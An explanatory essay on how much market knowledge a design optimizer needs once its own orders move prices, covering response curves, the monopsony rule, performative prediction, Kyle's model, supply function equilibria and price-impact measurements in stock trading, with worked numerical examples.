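# What a design optimizer must know about the market once its own orders move prices

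## Fixed prices and prices that respond

A design optimizer is software that searches possible designs for the one with the best value of some objective, usually cost or profit. The design can be for a battery cathode, a magnet, a power plant or a fuel blend. An engineer describes it by a list of variables (thicknesses, alloy fractions, capacities), adds constraints that rule out designs that would crack or overheat, and supplies a formula for the monetary value of each remaining design. The formula multiplies each quantity that a design uses by a price per unit and adds up the results, and the program compares the totals.

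In most such formulas the prices are looked-up constants. This works while the design's orders are small relative to the markets it buys from. A design that takes a large share of a year's supply of some metal raises that metal's price, so the constant in the formula is wrong for the design the program picked.

Prices matter a good deal to which design an optimizer chooses. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, collects several cases. Lithium iron phosphate cathodes, which contain no cobalt, grew from about 10 percent of the electric-vehicle battery market in 2020 to more than 55 percent in 2025. Engineers have long treated a copper price three times that of aluminium as the point at which to switch metals, but according to the paper, the measured response is mostly a change in how much of a material each product uses. The paper also cites a US Department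 of Energy estimate that makers of certain magnets would cut their use of heavy rare earths by about 43 percent if the price doubled. An optimizer given a wrong price will therefore choose the wrong amount of a material, and sometimes the wrong material.

### What a fixed price assumes

Economists call a decision-maker who treats prices as fixed a price taker. *Pooling problems under perfect and imperfect competition* (2021), which deals with plants that blend streams of material, defines a price taker as one who "does not anticipate any effect of its decisions on the prices". The plant's objective is then the price of each output times the flow sold, minus the variable and fixed costs of the inputs. The optimizer needs only the price in each market, not information about who else trades there.

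Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, explained why a single number, the price, can be enough. If tin becomes scarcer, its users don't need to find out whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for it. The price rises, so they use less, and the makers of substitutes adjust in turn. Hayek compared the producer to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials. But a producer's own large orders also move the price, and Hayek's wording leaves room for that. He claims that index values of this kind suffice "in any small change" when a single mind uses them to steer a whole economy.

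Price taking is an assumption in the decision-maker's model, and it may not match the market. Even a very large buyer can calculate as a price taker. A price maker is a decision-maker whose own quantity changes the price it pays or receives. In electricity, the two are usually distinguished by size. *Modelling power markets with multi-stage stochastic Nash equilibria* (2019) counts generators that are small relative to total demand as price takers, and those whose capacity is a significant part of the whole system as price makers, because their offers can change the spot price. The small generators' problem is called "bidding" and the large generators' problem "strategic bidding".

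### The response curve

A price maker has to replace the fixed price with a response curve, p(Q). This function gives the price at which the market settles when the decision-maker buys or sells Q units, accounting for everyone else's behaviour. It slopes up for a buyer and down for a seller. For a price taker it is flat, as Bergman (2020) draws it in *Price-Setting Buyers*. Financial traders study the same effect under the name price impact, the change in price that one order causes.

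Blair and Harrison (1991), in *Antitrust Policy and Monopsony*, construct what economists call the residual supply curve for one large buyer among many small ones. At a price p, sellers offer a total quantity S(p) and the small buyers take D(p), leaving S(p) − D(p) for the large buyer. To buy Q tonnes, the large buyer must pay the price at which this remainder equals Q. D(p) depends on other firms' designs. If the large buyer drives up the price of heavy rare earths, other magnet makers will redesign to use less, leaving more for the large buyer.

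The steepness of the curve is usually expressed as an elasticity: the percentage change in the quantity supplied divided by the percentage change in price that brought it about. Elasticity 2 means that a 1 percent higher price draws out 2 percent more. A little algebra on the residual supply curve shows how size enters. If the buyer takes a share s of the market, sellers as a whole have elasticity a, and the other buyers' demand falls by b percent for each 1 percent rise in price, then the elasticity that the large buyer faces is

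(a + (1 − s)·b) / s

If a and b are both 0.5, which are invented but not extreme values, a buyer with 1 percent of the market faces a supply elasticity of about 100, so its supply curve is practically flat. For a buyer with a quarter of the market, the elasticity is 3.5. The curve steepens gradually as the buyer's share grows, with no threshold at which a price taker becomes a price maker.

Estimating a and b for a real material is harder. According to notes from a Stanford forum, reproduced in *How quickly can sodium-ion learn?* (2024), a 10 percent increase in demand brings 3.3 percent more cobalt but 22 percent more lithium. These remarks are unattributed and relate supply to demand, whereas an elasticity relates supply to price, so they are useful for little beyond the contrast between the two metals. Cobalt is mined along with copper and nickel rather than on its own, which would make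 its supply slow to respond. *Quantifying Demand Shocks in the Green and Digital Transition* (2026) offers this as a possible explanation for the flat and very uncertain price response it estimates for cobalt.

The curve also depends on how long the buyer can wait. In the same study, the price of copper peaks three months after a demand shock, while the price of nickel peaks after six months and stays high for the full two years that the estimates cover. Over five years, however, supply responds markedly to a price shock, according to Banque de France (2025), which summarizes estimates from 318 mines in 43 countries. A project that needs its nickel within months should therefore use a different curve from one that buys the same tonnage over five years.

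The large buyer need not be a single firm. Boer, Pescatori and Stuermer (2024), in *Energy Transition Metals*, estimate that in a net-zero scenario the prices of copper, nickel, cobalt and lithium would reach their historical peaks and stay there for an unprecedented length of time. No single carmaker would cause that, but a program that plans a continent's energy system is in the position of the large buyer, even though it treats this year's metal prices as constants.

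### The cost of one more unit

What should a large buyer do with the curve? The whole order costs p(Q)·Q. McGraw Hill's *Monopsony* gets the cost of one more unit by differentiating that product:

cost of one more unit = p(Q) + Q·p′(Q)

The term p(Q) is the price of the extra unit itself. The term Q·p′(Q) is the increase in price, paid on every unit that the buyer was going to buy anyway. Since the elasticity of the curve is p / (Q·p′), the same expression can be written as

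p·(1 + 1/elasticity)

With an elasticity of 100, the correction is 1 percent, which is smaller than the error in most price forecasts, so an engineer can ignore it. With an elasticity of 3.5, the correction is 29 percent.

Macmillan's *Imperfectly Competitive Factor Markets* gives a wage example in which the correction is larger than the price. Syncrude, a big employer in the remote oil sands of Alberta, can hire 1,000 workers at $50,000 each or 1,100 at $60,000 each. Hiring the extra 100 raises the payroll from $50 million to $66 million. Of the added $16 million, $6 million pays the new workers and $10 million goes to raises for the existing 1,000, so each new worker costs the firm $160,000.

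The rule that follows, which economists call the monopsony rule, is to keep buying until the value of one more unit has fallen to p + Q·p′(Q). Strictly, a monopsony is a market with a single buyer, but the word now covers any market in which one buyer is large enough to move the price by changing how much it buys. Syncrude is a monopsonist in this broader sense, since it has competitors for its workers. For a large seller the formula is the same except that p′ is negative, so one more unit sold brings in less than its price.

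The derivation assumes that every unit trades at one price. A buyer who could pay each seller a different price would not have to pay every seller more in order to buy an extra unit, so the Q·p′ term would shrink or vanish.

### One alloy order, calculated twice

Suppose a project can use more or less of an alloy. It gains 100Q − Q²/2 from Q tonnes, so the first tonne is worth about 100 and each further tonne is worth one less than the tonne before. The price of the alloy is 20 + 0.5Q, so the market price is 20 before the project orders anything.

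An optimizer that reads the price as 20 orders until one more tonne is worth 20:

- 100 − Q = 20, so Q = 80.
- The forecast gain is 100·80 − 80²/2 = 4,800, the forecast bill is 20·80 = 1,600, and the forecast surplus is 3,200.
- With 80 tonnes on order, the price goes to 20 + 0.5·80 = 60. The bill is 4,800 and the surplus is 0.

The last tonne in this order is worth 20 to the project but, by the monopsony rule, adds 60 + 80·0.5 = 100 to the bill.

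An optimizer that has the response curve in its formula sets the value of one more tonne equal to its full cost, which is (20 + 0.5Q) + 0.5Q:

- 100 − Q = 20 + Q, so Q = 40.
- The price is 20 + 0.5·40 = 40, the gain is 3,200 and the bill is 1,600.
- The surplus is 1,600, as forecast.

(The elasticity at this point is 2, and 40·(1 + 1/2) = 60, which is also what the fortieth tonne is worth.)

The price taker's forecast error, the gap between the profit it predicted and the profit its choice earns, is 3,200. Its design loss, the profit it gives up by not choosing the best available design, is 1,600. Both come from the same mistake here, but either can occur without the other.

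Suppose the project is a bridge that is worth 10,000 and needs exactly 80 tonnes under every possible design. The optimizer still expects to pay 1,600 and pays 4,800, so the forecast error is again 3,200. The design loss is zero because no better design was available, but the budget must still cover the extra 3,200.

Macmillan's example of a uranium mine in a remote area illustrates the reverse case. With wages and revenue in thousands of dollars, the L-th miner adds 800 − 10L to revenue, and hiring L miners requires a wage of 10L − 100. If the mine hires one miner at a time for as long as the next one adds more revenue than the current wage, it stops at 45 miners and a wage of 350, which is the wage it assumed. Blair and Harrison put the buyer who ignores its own effect on price at the same point, where demand crosses supply. Under the monopsony rule, the mine would hire 30 miners at 200.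 The surplus works out to about $10.1 million with 45 miners and $13.5 million with 30. The mine therefore has no forecast error but a design loss of about $3.4 million, a quarter of what it could have earned.

Anyone who checks an optimizer by its record can see forecast error in the accounts but not design loss, because nobody built the better design. Finding that design requires the response curve or an experiment.

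### Four levels of market knowledge

Four levels are enough to describe how much an optimizer knows about the market. The examples are for the alloy project, and the last two are invented.

| Level | What the optimizer has | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | One number per market | Alloy costs 20 a tonne |
| Response curve | The price as a function of its own quantity | Alloy costs 20 + 0.5Q a tonne |
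| Market simulation or equilibrium model | The costs, bids and rules of all participants, from which a program computes the price | If the second-largest smelter closes, 40 tonnes will cost 55 a tonne instead of 40 |
| Counterparty model | One particular party's information, limits or strategy | The smelter in the next valley must raise cash by March and will settle for 33 a tonne |

A market simulation computes prices from the participants' bids and the market rules. An equilibrium model also assumes that the other firms maximize profit, and solves for prices at which no firm gains by changing its own choice. *Modelling an electricity market oligopoly with a competitive fringe and generation investments* (2020) puts such a model inside an optimization problem, in which a large generator chooses how much plant to build and how much power to sell. The market price is a function of total generation,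 so the generator's own output moves it. The constraints include, for every small firm, the equations that hold when that firm has made its own best choice, so the model accounts for how the small firms respond to any quantity the large generator picks.

Running such a model once for each possible Q produces a response curve. The curve contains less information than the model and becomes outdated when a rival builds a plant or a smelter shuts, which is when the full model is worth the effort. A curve also assumes that sellers take the price as given and choose how much to supply. Sellers with market power may not behave that way. *Welfare Effects of Buyer and Seller Power* (Demirer and Rubens, 2025) finds that when both sides have some power, the relative elasticity of upstream supply and downstream demand determines whose power distorts the market.

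The counterparty model differs in that it describes a particular party. Blair and Harrison describe a lawsuit in which beef producers pointed out that they had to sell a fattened steer within three weeks of its reaching the right grade. A buyer can infer from this general fact that the supply curve is close to vertical over those weeks. If the buyer also knows that one rancher's herd reached the grade nineteen days ago, the buyer can base an offer on that rancher having about two days left to sell.

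This difference in kind has brought the question into discussions of AI. Some researchers propose building very capable AI systems that know about materials, physics and engineering but not about people and what they will do. A design optimizer looks like a good candidate, but a very capable one would presumably work on projects large enough to move prices. The alloy buyer in the example needed only two numbers, 20 and 0.5, which contain no information about anyone's intentions and which a person could have typed in. But if a good design at scale depends on predicting how rivals will react, or what a particular smelter will accept, the system has to model buyers and sellers, and its knowledge is no longer only technical.

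## What economic theory says a price maker needs to know

In a large market, a trader who treats prices as fixed gives up very little. Postlewaite and Roberts (1976), in *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies*, measured this loss as the amount one consumer could gain by misstating its demand to move the price in its favour. The gain is generally positive in an economy of any given size, but they proved that it goes to zero as the number of consumers grows, provided that the economy grows by replication (more copies of every consumer) or approaches a limit at which a small change in the economy makes only a small change in the equilibrium price.

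For the alloy project, with its price of 20 + 0.5Q, the gain from using the response curve shrinks quickly as the market grows. If the market contains n copies of the project and its suppliers, and every project treats the price as fixed, the price settles at 46.7 for every n, and each project buys 53.3 tonnes and keeps a surplus of 1,422. If one project uses its response curve while the others still treat the price as fixed, it earns an extra 178 when n is 1, 41 when n is 2, 1.6 when n is 10 and less than 0.02 when n is 100. The curve has a slope of 1/(3n − 1), because when the price rises by one, each set of suppliers offers two more tonnes and each rival project buys one tonne less. The gain falls roughly in proportion to 1/n², because the project's influence on the price and the quantity it should hold back both shrink in proportion to 1/n.

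The condition about small changes excludes cases where even a tiny buyer can move the price sharply. Suppose smelters can make 1,000 tonnes of alloy at a cost of 20 each, and the next tonne costs 90. If buyers want 1,001 tonnes, the price is 90, and any buyer that drops one tonne brings it down to 20, however small its share. Azevedo and Budish (2017), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, note that such a case is always possible in a uniform-price auction, where everybody pays the same clearing price. They therefore judge a bidder's incentives before it knows the other bids, when such a coincidence is improbable. By that test, bidding one's true demand is nearly optimal in a large uniform-price auction. It is not nearly optimal in a pay-as-bid auction, where each winner pays its own bid, because even a tiny bidder wants to bid just above the clearing price. That bidder needs a forecast of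 the clearing price as well as its own valuation.

The Wharton School allocates course places with a mechanism that passes the test. Its training manual told students to report their true preferences, explaining, "You cannot influence the clearing price (you are only one of 1600 students)."

Traders in a large market are not always price takers. Rostek and Weretka (2015, *Journal of Economic Theory*) show that they may not be when each trader's valuation depends on what the others know, as it might for buyers who stock up on a metal to resell it. Firms that meet in the same market year after year might also keep prices high by watching one another. Green, in *Noncooperative Price Taking in Large Dynamic Markets*, found that many firms cannot sustain this unless information is extraordinarily precise, because no single firm is visible enough to the rest.

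### A large buyer and many passive sellers

A buyer whose orders move the price gets a surplus of V(Q) − p(Q)·Q, where V(Q) is the value of Q tonnes and p(Q) is the price per tonne when it buys that quantity. The market affects this surplus only through p. If the sellers are passive, meaning that each offers whatever quantity is most profitable at the current price, the response curve p(Q) is all the buyer needs to know about the market. It gains nothing by learning who the sellers are or why their costs rise.

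Weretka (2005) points out in *Endogenous Market Power* that a trader at its best quantity uses only the price and the slope of the curve there, as long as the cost of moving away from that quantity is well behaved. With several materials, the slope becomes a matrix whose entry in row k and column l is the change in the price of good k when the trader buys one more unit of good l. Some entries can be negative. For example, buying more nickel may lower the price of cobalt, because miners produce the two together. Weretka's matrices are symmetric, so a design with 30 materials has 30 prices and 465 distinct slopes. An optimizer that is still searching also needs the curve between the quantities it compares, which may be far apart.

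A price maker can need to know only its own price impact even when the other traders are not passive. Rostek and Weretka (2015), in *Dynamic Thin Markets*, model a market in which every trader knows that it moves the price and submits a schedule of how much it would buy or sell at each price. They prove that the equilibrium is the same as if each trader faced an anonymous market and knew only a correct estimate of its own price impact. Software that large investors use to plan their trades works this way. The traders in the model also split their orders to reduce the total cost of their price impact, even when nobody has private information.

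However, a response curve has to include what rivals will do, and a curve that leaves this out can be worse than none. *On the incentive for price‐taking behavior* describes a "Naiver's Paradox", in which a firm that ignores its own effect on the price earns at least as much as rivals that account for theirs. In a small example that reproduces this result, five firms sell the same product at a price of 100 minus their total output, and making q units costs a firm q²/2.

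- If all five account for their own effect on the price and take the others' output as given, each earns 306.
- If one of them instead treats the price as fixed, it produces more, the other four cut back, and it earns 312.5 while they earn 234 each.
- If that firm knows how the others will cut back and can commit to its output before they choose theirs, it earns 333.

With two firms, the price taker earns 800 but would have earned 937.5 by calculating as its rival does. In this example, a firm earns more as a price taker only when there are at least five firms. In the first case, all the firms know the slope of demand, but each firm's curve leaves out the others' reactions.

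### An optimizer that re-reads the price

Suppose the alloy project has no market model. Each year the optimizer reads the latest price, treats it as a constant, and orders alloy until one more tonne is worth only that price. The smelters' costs stay the same from year to year.

| Year | Price read | Tonnes ordered | Price paid | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 80 | 60 | 0 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 1,600 |
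| 3 | 40 | 60 | 50 | 1,200 |
| 4 | 50 | 50 | 45 | 1,500 |
| 5 | 45 | 55 | 47.5 | 1,375 |
| Eventually | 46.7 | 53.3 | 46.7 | 1,422 |

The order in year 2 happens to be the best possible one, but the optimizer moves away from it. It paid 40 a tonne and the last tonne was worth 60, so by its formula it should buy more. It settles at the quantity whose price leads it to order the same quantity again. There, like the uranium mine, it has no forecast error but still has a design loss, which here is 178, or 11 percent of the best surplus.

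How large the loss is depends on two slopes. Let s be the rise in price for each extra tonne ordered, and d the fall in the value of the next tonne for each tonne bought. Here s is 0.5 and d is 1. When both curves are straight lines, the loss at the settling point is this share of the best surplus:

(s / (s + d))²

If s were 0.05, it would be 0.2 percent, so in a nearly flat market an optimizer that re-reads the price does almost as well as one given the whole curve.

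The same slopes determine whether the orders settle. If one year's order is too large, the next is too small by s/d times the error, so the errors die out only if s is smaller than d. With a steeper supply curve, where the price is 20 + 1.25Q, the optimizer observes a price of 20 and orders 80 tonnes, which pushes the price to 120. No tonne is worth that much, so the next year it orders nothing, the price returns to 20, and it orders 80 again. It loses 4,800 in every year that it buys. The best order would have been 22.9 tonnes, with a surplus of 914.

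Moving only halfway from the last order to the newly calculated one stops the cycling. The orders then run 80, 40, 35, 35.6 and stay close to 35.6. But the surplus there is 632, still 31 percent below the best, because smaller steps don't change where the orders settle.

The project's own records contain the missing knowledge. In the original market, the project bought 80 tonnes at 60 and then 40 tonnes at 40, so the slope is 20/40 = 0.5 and the price with no order is 20. An optimizer that drew a line through those two points would order 40 tonnes from then on. In a real market, prices also move for other reasons, and most of the work in estimating the slope is separating the effect of one's own orders from those other causes.

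### Stable and optimal points in machine learning

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies the same loop for predictive models whose predictions change the outcomes they predict. Its example is a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges the applicant a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. When such a model goes wrong, the usual remedy is to retrain it on the newest data, which corresponds to reading the price again.

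They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. A model is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that the first model produces, so retraining on that data would return the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model does better when each is tested on the data that it produces. In the alloy project, the order corresponds to the model and the price to the data. An order of 53.3 tonnes is stable, and an order of 40 tonnes is optimal. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of later work, states that in general neither property implies the other.

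Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the gap between the stable and optimal θ with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX, and the true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX, so ε measures how strongly the prediction affects the outcome. The stable θ is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, they are 0.25 and 0.33. The two are equal only without feedback.

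Their main theorem gives a condition under which retraining settles:

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most that the data shift per unit change in the model, γ is the least curvature of the loss function, and β is a bound on how fast the slope of the loss changes with the model or the data. For the alloy project, γ and β are both 1 and ε is the supply slope s, so the theorem reproduces the condition that s must be less than 1. The paper also proves that the theorem's condition is tight, meaning that retraining can fail to settle whenever ε is γ/β or more.

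Another theorem limits the distance between stable and optimal points to 2Lε/γ, where L is the most that the loss changes per unit change in the data. This limit is useful only when feedback is weak. In the alloy example L is 80, because raising the price by 1 adds 80 to the cost of 80 tonnes. With a slope of 0.5 the limit is 80 tonnes, which is uninformative because orders between 0 and 80 cannot differ by more than that. With a slope of 0.005 it is 0.8 tonnes.

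Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, stress that a stable model can be far from optimal, and develop methods that search for the optimum directly. They identify conditions on the loss and on how the data shift under which the problem has a single valley, so a search needs fewer trials than a generic trial-and-error method. All of these methods still require learning something about D, the counterpart of the response curve. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that D never changes, so using the same model at two different times must produce the same data.

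### Prices that move because of what an order reveals

The alloy's price rises because further tonnes cost more to make. Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, showed how an order can move a price when supplying another unit costs nothing extra. His one-period model has a single asset and three kinds of trader:

- An insider knows what the asset will turn out to be worth, v. Everybody else knows only that v follows a normal distribution with mean p₀ and standard deviation σ_v.
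- Noise traders buy or sell a random total u for reasons unrelated to v. It has mean zero and standard deviation σ_u.
- Market makers see only the combined order, y = x + u, where x is the insider's order. They set the price at their best estimate of v given y.

To find the equilibrium, Kyle supposes that the market makers raise the price in proportion to the combined order, p = p₀ + λy. The insider then expects to earn (v − p₀ − λx)·x, which is largest when x = β(v − p₀), with β = 1/(2λ).

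The market makers know that the insider trades in this way. The best estimate of v from y is a regression line, whose slope is the covariance of v and y divided by the variance of y:

λ = βσ_v² / (β²σ_v² + σ_u²)

Substituting β = 1/(2λ) and solving gives

λ = σ_v / (2σ_u)

If σ_v is 10 and σ_u is 1,000 shares, λ is 0.005. An insider who knows that the asset is worth 10 more than people expect buys 1,000 shares, pushes the price up by 5 on average, and expects to earn 5,000. The price then reflects half of the insider's information. An insider who ignored λ would have no best order, because every additional share would appear to earn 10.

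Kyle proved that his model has only one equilibrium with linear rules. Roşu (2012), in *Uniqueness of Equilibrium in the Kyle (1985) Model*, reduces the question of whether non-linear equilibria exist to whether a certain functional equation has only one solution.

To choose an order, the insider needs only λ, which describes how the price responds to orders. But λ depends on what the market makers believe about the insider. If they come to think that the insider's information is worth twice as much (σ_v doubles), the price impact of every share doubles, although nothing about the asset or the noise traders has changed. Something similar could happen to a manufacturer that orders a large amount of a minor metal, since suppliers may infer that it has found a profitable use. Suppliers who think a buyer has unusually good designs have a reason to raise the price more for that buyer than for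 an ordinary one of the same size. A response curve estimated from ordinary buyers' orders would then underestimate how much that buyer's orders raise the price.

A trader may be worse off accounting for its own price impact than taking prices as given. *Strategic Informed Trading and the Value of Private Information* (2024) finds that this happens to an insider who is sufficiently risk averse compared with the uninformed trader and has a poor enough signal.

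When traders differ, a price and its slope can leave out information that matters. In *Dynamic Trading*, some traders find it costly to hold a position and want to trade quickly, while others can wait. The price then no longer summarizes what the others know, and each trader wants to know how much of the trading came from each group. A seminar announcement from the Swiss university EPFL lists ways to find out: watching order sizes, checking whether recent orders went through near the buying or selling price, or paying for retail investors' orders. A trader who does any of this is building a model of the other participants.

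### Sellers that choose their own schedules

Passive sellers are a poor description of a metal that two or three firms smelt. Economists describe such firms by supply functions, schedules of the quantity that a firm will sell at each price. Suppose two smelters can make alloy at 20 a tonne, and buyers together take 120 − p tonnes at price p. If one smelter's schedule rises by b tonnes for each 1 rise in price, the other sells most profitably at the price where its own sales equal (p − 20)(b + 1). When both have the same slope, the price is

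p = 20 + 100/(2b + 3)

A slope of 0 gives an equilibrium price of 53, a slope of 1 gives 40, and a very high slope gives a price just above 20. When demand is known, each smelter uses only one point on its schedule, so it can choose any slope around that point without lowering its profit. That slope determines how hard the other smelter competes.

Klemperer and Meyer (1989), in *Supply Function Equilibria in Oligopoly under Uncertainty*, found that there are generally an enormous number of equilibria when firms face no uncertainty. Uncertain demand greatly reduces that number, because each firm's supply schedule must then be the best choice across a range of possible demand curves, so more of its points matter. The schedules are steeper, meaning that quantity responds less to price, when there are fewer firms or when costs rise more quickly relative to demand. A firm with a vertical schedule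 in effect fixes a quantity, and one with a horizontal schedule fixes a price.

An optimizer could therefore have exact data on both smelters' costs and on every buyer's demand and still be unable to compute the price of the alloy. It would also need the smelters' schedules, from their past bids or from an assumption about how they compete. Weretka disagrees, arguing that the predictions vary so much because the standard theory puts no limit on how firms would behave away from equilibrium. If every trader responds optimally to any price, then costs and preferences do determine the slope, and industries with nearly constant costs are fairly competitive even with few firms. On that theory, the alloy's price should be close to 20. Determining which theory fits a given industry requires data on its sellers.

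More sellers make the problem easier. *Strategic Supply Function Competition with Private Information* (2011) finds that sellers' private information about related costs gives them extra market power, but that the equilibrium becomes price taking as the number of sellers grows.

### One buyer and one seller

Suppose only one smelter makes the alloy, and the project is its only customer. Making Q tonnes costs the smelter 20Q + Q²/4, so its marginal cost at each quantity equals the price on the old supply curve. Their combined gain is largest at 53.3 tonnes. That quantity is worth 3,911 to the project and costs the smelter 1,778, so any total payment between those amounts leaves both better off than no deal. The price could be anything from 33 to 73 a tonne, and there is no response curve to determine it.

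Each side's alternatives narrow the range. If the project has another design that uses a different metal and earns a surplus of 1,600, it will pay at most 2,311 for the alloy. If the smelter could earn 500 by making something else, it will accept no less than 2,278. The unit price must therefore lie between 42.7 and 43.3.

Suppose that the two sides split the gain from a deal equally, as in John Nash's standard solution to bargaining problems, and that the smelter has no alternative. The project pays 2,844 without the second design to fall back on and 2,044 with it, even though it never builds that design. An optimizer that kept only the best design would therefore raise the project's payment by 800.

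Usually each side knows only its own alternatives and costs. The smelter has a reason to overstate its costs, and the project has a reason to understate what the alloy is worth to it. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when it is uncertain whether a trade would benefit both sides, no voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy can ensure that they trade whenever it would. The loss from missed trades shrinks as the number of buyers and sellers grows. With only one of each, facts about the other side, such as whether the smelter must raise cash by March, are worth money.

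Weretka says his framework gives even this case a definite price and quantity. It does so by assuming that each side responds to any price by choosing the quantity that is best for it, which leaves out the threat to walk away.

### Curves fitted under an old policy

Robert Lucas, a macroeconomist, argued in 1976 that a statistical relationship fitted to past behaviour can break down when somebody changes policy based on it. The usual example is the Phillips curve, the finding that unemployment had been lower when inflation was higher. Workers and firms had based their decisions on the old policy and would decide differently under a new one, so a government could not rely on higher inflation to lower unemployment, as some economists had inferred it could.

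A response curve depends on other people's decisions, which can change when the project's own buying changes. Suppose an engineer fits 20 + 0.5Q to data from years when the project ordered alloy only occasionally. If the project starts to buy 40 tonnes every year, smelters may build capacity for it and flatten the curve, or rival buyers may sign long contracts before each order and make the curve steeper. In Kyle's model, the change can be calculated. If the insider in the numerical example halves or doubles its orders for any given piece of information, λ falls from 0.005 to 0.004 once the market makers have noticed.

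Sellers can also learn the optimizer's rule. Smelters that know the project bases its orders on the last published price could agree to publish 20 and charge 60 on delivery. The project would order 80 tonnes each year and earn nothing, and checking the published price again would never correct the mistake.

Lucas's remedy was to model the decisions themselves. For the alloy, that means using the smelters' costs, capacities and aims to calculate what they would do under the new buying pattern. This is an equilibrium model, and its predictions hold under new conditions only to the extent that its assumptions about competition do.

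### When each level of knowledge is enough

- A fixed price is enough when one more unit hardly moves the price, everyone pays a common clearing price, and no single order can decide between two very different prices. It is also enough for choosing a design, though not for setting a budget, if all workable designs need the same quantity.
- A fixed price that the optimizer re-reads after each order is enough when orders repeat under stable conditions, the supply slope is smaller than the demand slope, and a loss of (s/(s + d))² is tolerable.
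- A response curve is enough when sellers are passive, or when the curve already includes the reactions of sellers and rivals. The optimizer must also keep to quantities and a buying pattern like those behind the estimate, and the other traders' beliefs about it must stay the same.
- A market simulation or equilibrium model is enough when new plants, new rivals or the optimizer's own new policy would change the curve, provided that the model has the right costs and the right account of how the sellers compete.
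- A counterparty model is necessary when the price depends on what one particular party would do without a deal, or on which traders are behind the orders.

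## Measurements of price impact in financial markets

Stock exchanges provide the best measurements of how a trader's own quantity moves the price, because they record every order and large investors trade on them daily. The order book lists offers to sell, sorted by price. A market order to buy trades immediately, starting with the cheapest offers. In *The "double" square-root law*, Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025) report that the shares waiting at the best price amount to about 0.01 percent of a day's trading for the most liquid stocks in Tokyo. A fund that wants to buy 1 percent of a day's volume therefore wants about a hundred times the shares on offer at that price. Its software splits the whole purchase, called a metaorder, into many small trades called child orders.

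### Planning a large sale

*Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions* (Almgren and Chriss, 1999) models a trader who must sell X shares by a deadline. Each sale has a temporary impact, which lowers the price only for shares sold in the same interval, and a permanent impact, which lowers the price of all later sales. The price also moves at random. Selling faster increases the cost of temporary impact but reduces the trader's exposure to these random moves.

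Let n_k be the number of shares sold on day k and x_k the number still held afterwards. If both impacts are proportional to the quantity sold, with coefficients η (temporary) and γ (permanent), and σ is the standard deviation of the daily price change, then

expected cost = γ·Σ n_k·x_k + η·Σ n_k²

variance of cost = σ²·Σ x_k²

The trader chooses the schedule with the lowest expected cost plus λ times the variance, where λ measures how much the trader dislikes risk. The permanent term hardly affects the choice because the sum in it equals (X² − Σ n_k²)/2, so when the pieces are small the term is about γX²/2 under any schedule.

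Hendricks and Wilcox (2014), in *A reinforcement learning extension to the Almgren-Chriss framework for optimal trade execution*, state the solution. With T the deadline and t_k the end of day k,

x_k = X · sinh(κ(T − t_k)) / sinh(κT)

Here sinh(z) = (e^z − e^−z)/2 and cosh(z) = (e^z + e^−z)/2. For daily sales without permanent impact, κ satisfies cosh κ = 1 + λσ²/(2η). A larger κ means faster selling.

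Suppose the trader has 100,000 shares worth $50 each and five days to sell them. The price moves by about $1 a day, selling 10,000 shares in a day lowers that day's price by 10 cents (η = 0.00001), there is no permanent impact, and λ is 0.000005. Then cosh κ is 1.25 and κ is ln 2, so the holding roughly halves each day.

| | All at once | Equal parts | Best schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold on day 1 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 50,147 |
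| Day 2 | 0 | 20,000 | 25,220 |
| Day 3 | 0 | 20,000 | 12,903 |
| Day 4 | 0 | 20,000 | 7,038 |
| Day 5 | 0 | 20,000 | 4,692 |
| Expected cost | $100,000 | $20,000 | $33,900 |
| Standard deviation of cost | $0 | $109,500 | $57,000 |
| Expected cost + λ·variance | $100,000 | $80,000 | $50,100 |

Trading in equal parts costs the least on average, so a trader who doesn't mind risk would choose it. The trader here instead pays an extra $13,900 to cut the standard deviation nearly in half.

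The trader can fix the whole schedule in advance, because the model's price moves are independent from day to day and the risk penalty treats gains and losses alike. Almgren and Chriss also calculated that the gain from exploiting correlations between successive price moves is small and does not grow with the order, so it matters less as orders get larger. Hendricks and Wilcox gained more by training a learning agent on South African shares to speed up or slow down the schedule according to current trading volume and the gap between the best buying and selling prices. The agent lowered the cost of trading by up to 10.3 percent on average.

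The inputs to the calculation are the order's size, the deadline, the volatility, the trader's attitude to risk and the impact coefficients, none of which describes a counterparty. The assumption that impact is proportional to quantity is doubtful, because measurements of large orders contradict it.

### The square-root law

The average impact of a metaorder follows, to a good approximation,

impact = Y·σ·√(Q/V)

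The price impact of a metaorder can be estimated as Yσ√(Q/V), where Q is the size of the metaorder, V is the market's daily trading volume, σ is the daily volatility as a percentage of the price, and Y is a coefficient of about 1. If σ is 2 percent and Y is 1, an order of 1 percent of daily volume moves the price by 0.2 percent, and an order of 10 percent moves it by 0.63 percent.

Scaling up the smaller order's impact in proportion to size would predict an impact of 2 percent for the larger order, about three times too much. An optimizer that measured its impact on small orders and extrapolated this way would turn down large trades worth making. Kyle's model assumes that impact is proportional to order size, so it also overestimates the impact of large metaorders.

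A metaorder's cost also differs from that of the alloy in the earlier examples, because each child order trades at its own price. According to *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025), the price during a metaorder rises with the square root of the quantity bought so far. The average price paid is therefore two thirds of the way from the starting price to the final one, so the order that moves the price by 0.63 percent costs 0.42 percent on average. The Q·p′ term of the monopsony rule drops out, and a trader who knew what a share was worth could keep buying until the live price reached that value, without a response curve. The curve is still necessary for decisions made beforehand, such as how to divide a budget among fifty stocks.

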